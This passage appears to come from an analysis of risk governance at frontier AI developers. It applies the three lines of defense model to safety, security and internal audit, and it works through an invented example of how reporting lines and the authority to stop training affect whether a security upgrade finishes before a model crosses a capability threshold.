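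| Third | Internal audit | Auditing the model tests and the controls on weights |

Safety and security teams each do both first-line and second-line work. On a safety team, an engineer who builds a classifier does first-line work by managing a risk directly, while a colleague who decides whether the classifier is good enough does second-line work by challenging what the engineer built. A CISO may run the firewalls and also write the rules that other departments must follow. EY, a consultancy, treats the choice between putting the CISO in the first or second line as a trade-off between independence, the power to make decisions and closeness to IT. It adds that the CISO's seniority affects access to decision-makers in either line.

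Schuett advised AI companies not to give second-line duties to technical safety teams, because these teams rarely saw themselves as responsible for risk management. This was less true by the end of 2023, when OpenAI gave its Preparedness team the job of rating dangerous models. His other concern, that two teams may each assume the other is handling a risk, still applies. A joint department could prevent this, but it would put the people who build defences and the people who challenge them under the same manager.

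Anthropic's arrangement fits the three lines of defense model poorly, even without a joint department. Schuett would put Jared Kaplan in the first line as chief science officer, but Kaplan is also Responsible Scaling Officer, a post that involves second-line work. That post also gives him a share in decisions about training and deployment, which is more power than the second line usually has. At OpenAI, moving the safety teams under research brought them closer to the people they were supposed to challenge. Critics of the model had already seen this problem in banks, where risk staff who worked too closely with profit-seeking colleagues sometimes adopted their attitudes.

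Internal audit, the third line, could reduce the danger of a joint department judging its own work, but only if the auditors were independent of both safety and security and reported directly to the board. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) argues for internal audit at frontier developers. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, assessments of security controls go to the chief executive or a designee rather than the board. The EU Code of Practice is closer to Schuett's model because it has separate roles for monitoring and audit.

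Auditors also need cooperation and expertise. In a 2025 survey described in The IIA's *Natural Allies*, 75% of 392 respondents rated the relationship between internal audit and information security as effective or very effective. An auditor at a frontier developer would also have to understand tests of dangerous abilities, which few auditors have experience with. The model's benefits are uncertain even in ordinary companies. It is popular, but Schuett found no high-quality studies showing that it reduced risk.

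The model is also too slow for some security decisions. Quarterly reports and audits can show that nobody has the authority to stop a dangerous run, but they cannot stop one within 30 minutes.

### A six-month forecast and a nine-month upgrade

In this invented example, a developer expects its next model to cross a capability threshold in six months, but the required security upgrade will take nine. Its 20 security engineers need six months to build the new controls. Outside specialists then need three months to test them, and extra staff cannot shorten the testing.

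The company needs 40 engineers from the first day to finish on time, assuming the engineering work divides evenly and new engineers are useful immediately. Suppose the head of safety hears the forecast first but can lend only five engineers. The head of engineering can lend ten without delaying a product launch. The chief executive can transfer 20, but takes a month to hear both departments and decide.

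| Security reports to | Extra engineers | Start | Upgrade finished | Time past the threshold |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Head of safety | 5 | Immediately | 7.8 months | 1.8 months |
| Head of engineering | 10 | Immediately | 7.0 months | 1.0 month |
| Chief executive | 20 | After one month | 6.5 months | 0.5 months |

The chief executive's delay sets the work back less than the other managers' lack of staff. But this ranking depends on the assumptions, because a head of safety who could lend 20 engineers immediately would finish exactly on time. A real company would therefore need to compare how many people each manager can move and how quickly, which it can't infer from their titles.

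In all three cases in the table, the security upgrade is late. If nobody has to stop training, the company will have a dangerous model with inadequate security for between two weeks and almost two months. If a rule requires training to pause just before the threshold, the model is delayed by that long instead. The company therefore avoids the danger only if someone has the power to stop training, and the reporting line then determines how long the pause lasts.

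Stop authority matters even more if the model advances faster than forecast. If it crosses the threshold after four months, the upgrade will be between 2.5 and 3.8 months late, so even the best arrangement does worse than the worst one under the original forecast. A pause can prevent this if tests detect the model's progress in time. If the model instead takes eight months to reach the threshold, all three managers finish the upgrade before then, whereas the original nine-month plan would still have been late. In that case, finding extra engineers makes a pause unnecessary.

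It also matters who can order the pause. A head of engineering might hesitate to stop a model needed for a product launch. A joint head of safety and security would have to stop the company's main project because their own department was late, and might be tempted to revise the threshold instead. An automatic rule would work better, whatever the reporting line, if someone outside the project checked whether the company had met it. The company would still have to restrict access to saved copies, because a thief could take a model just below the threshold and continue training it.
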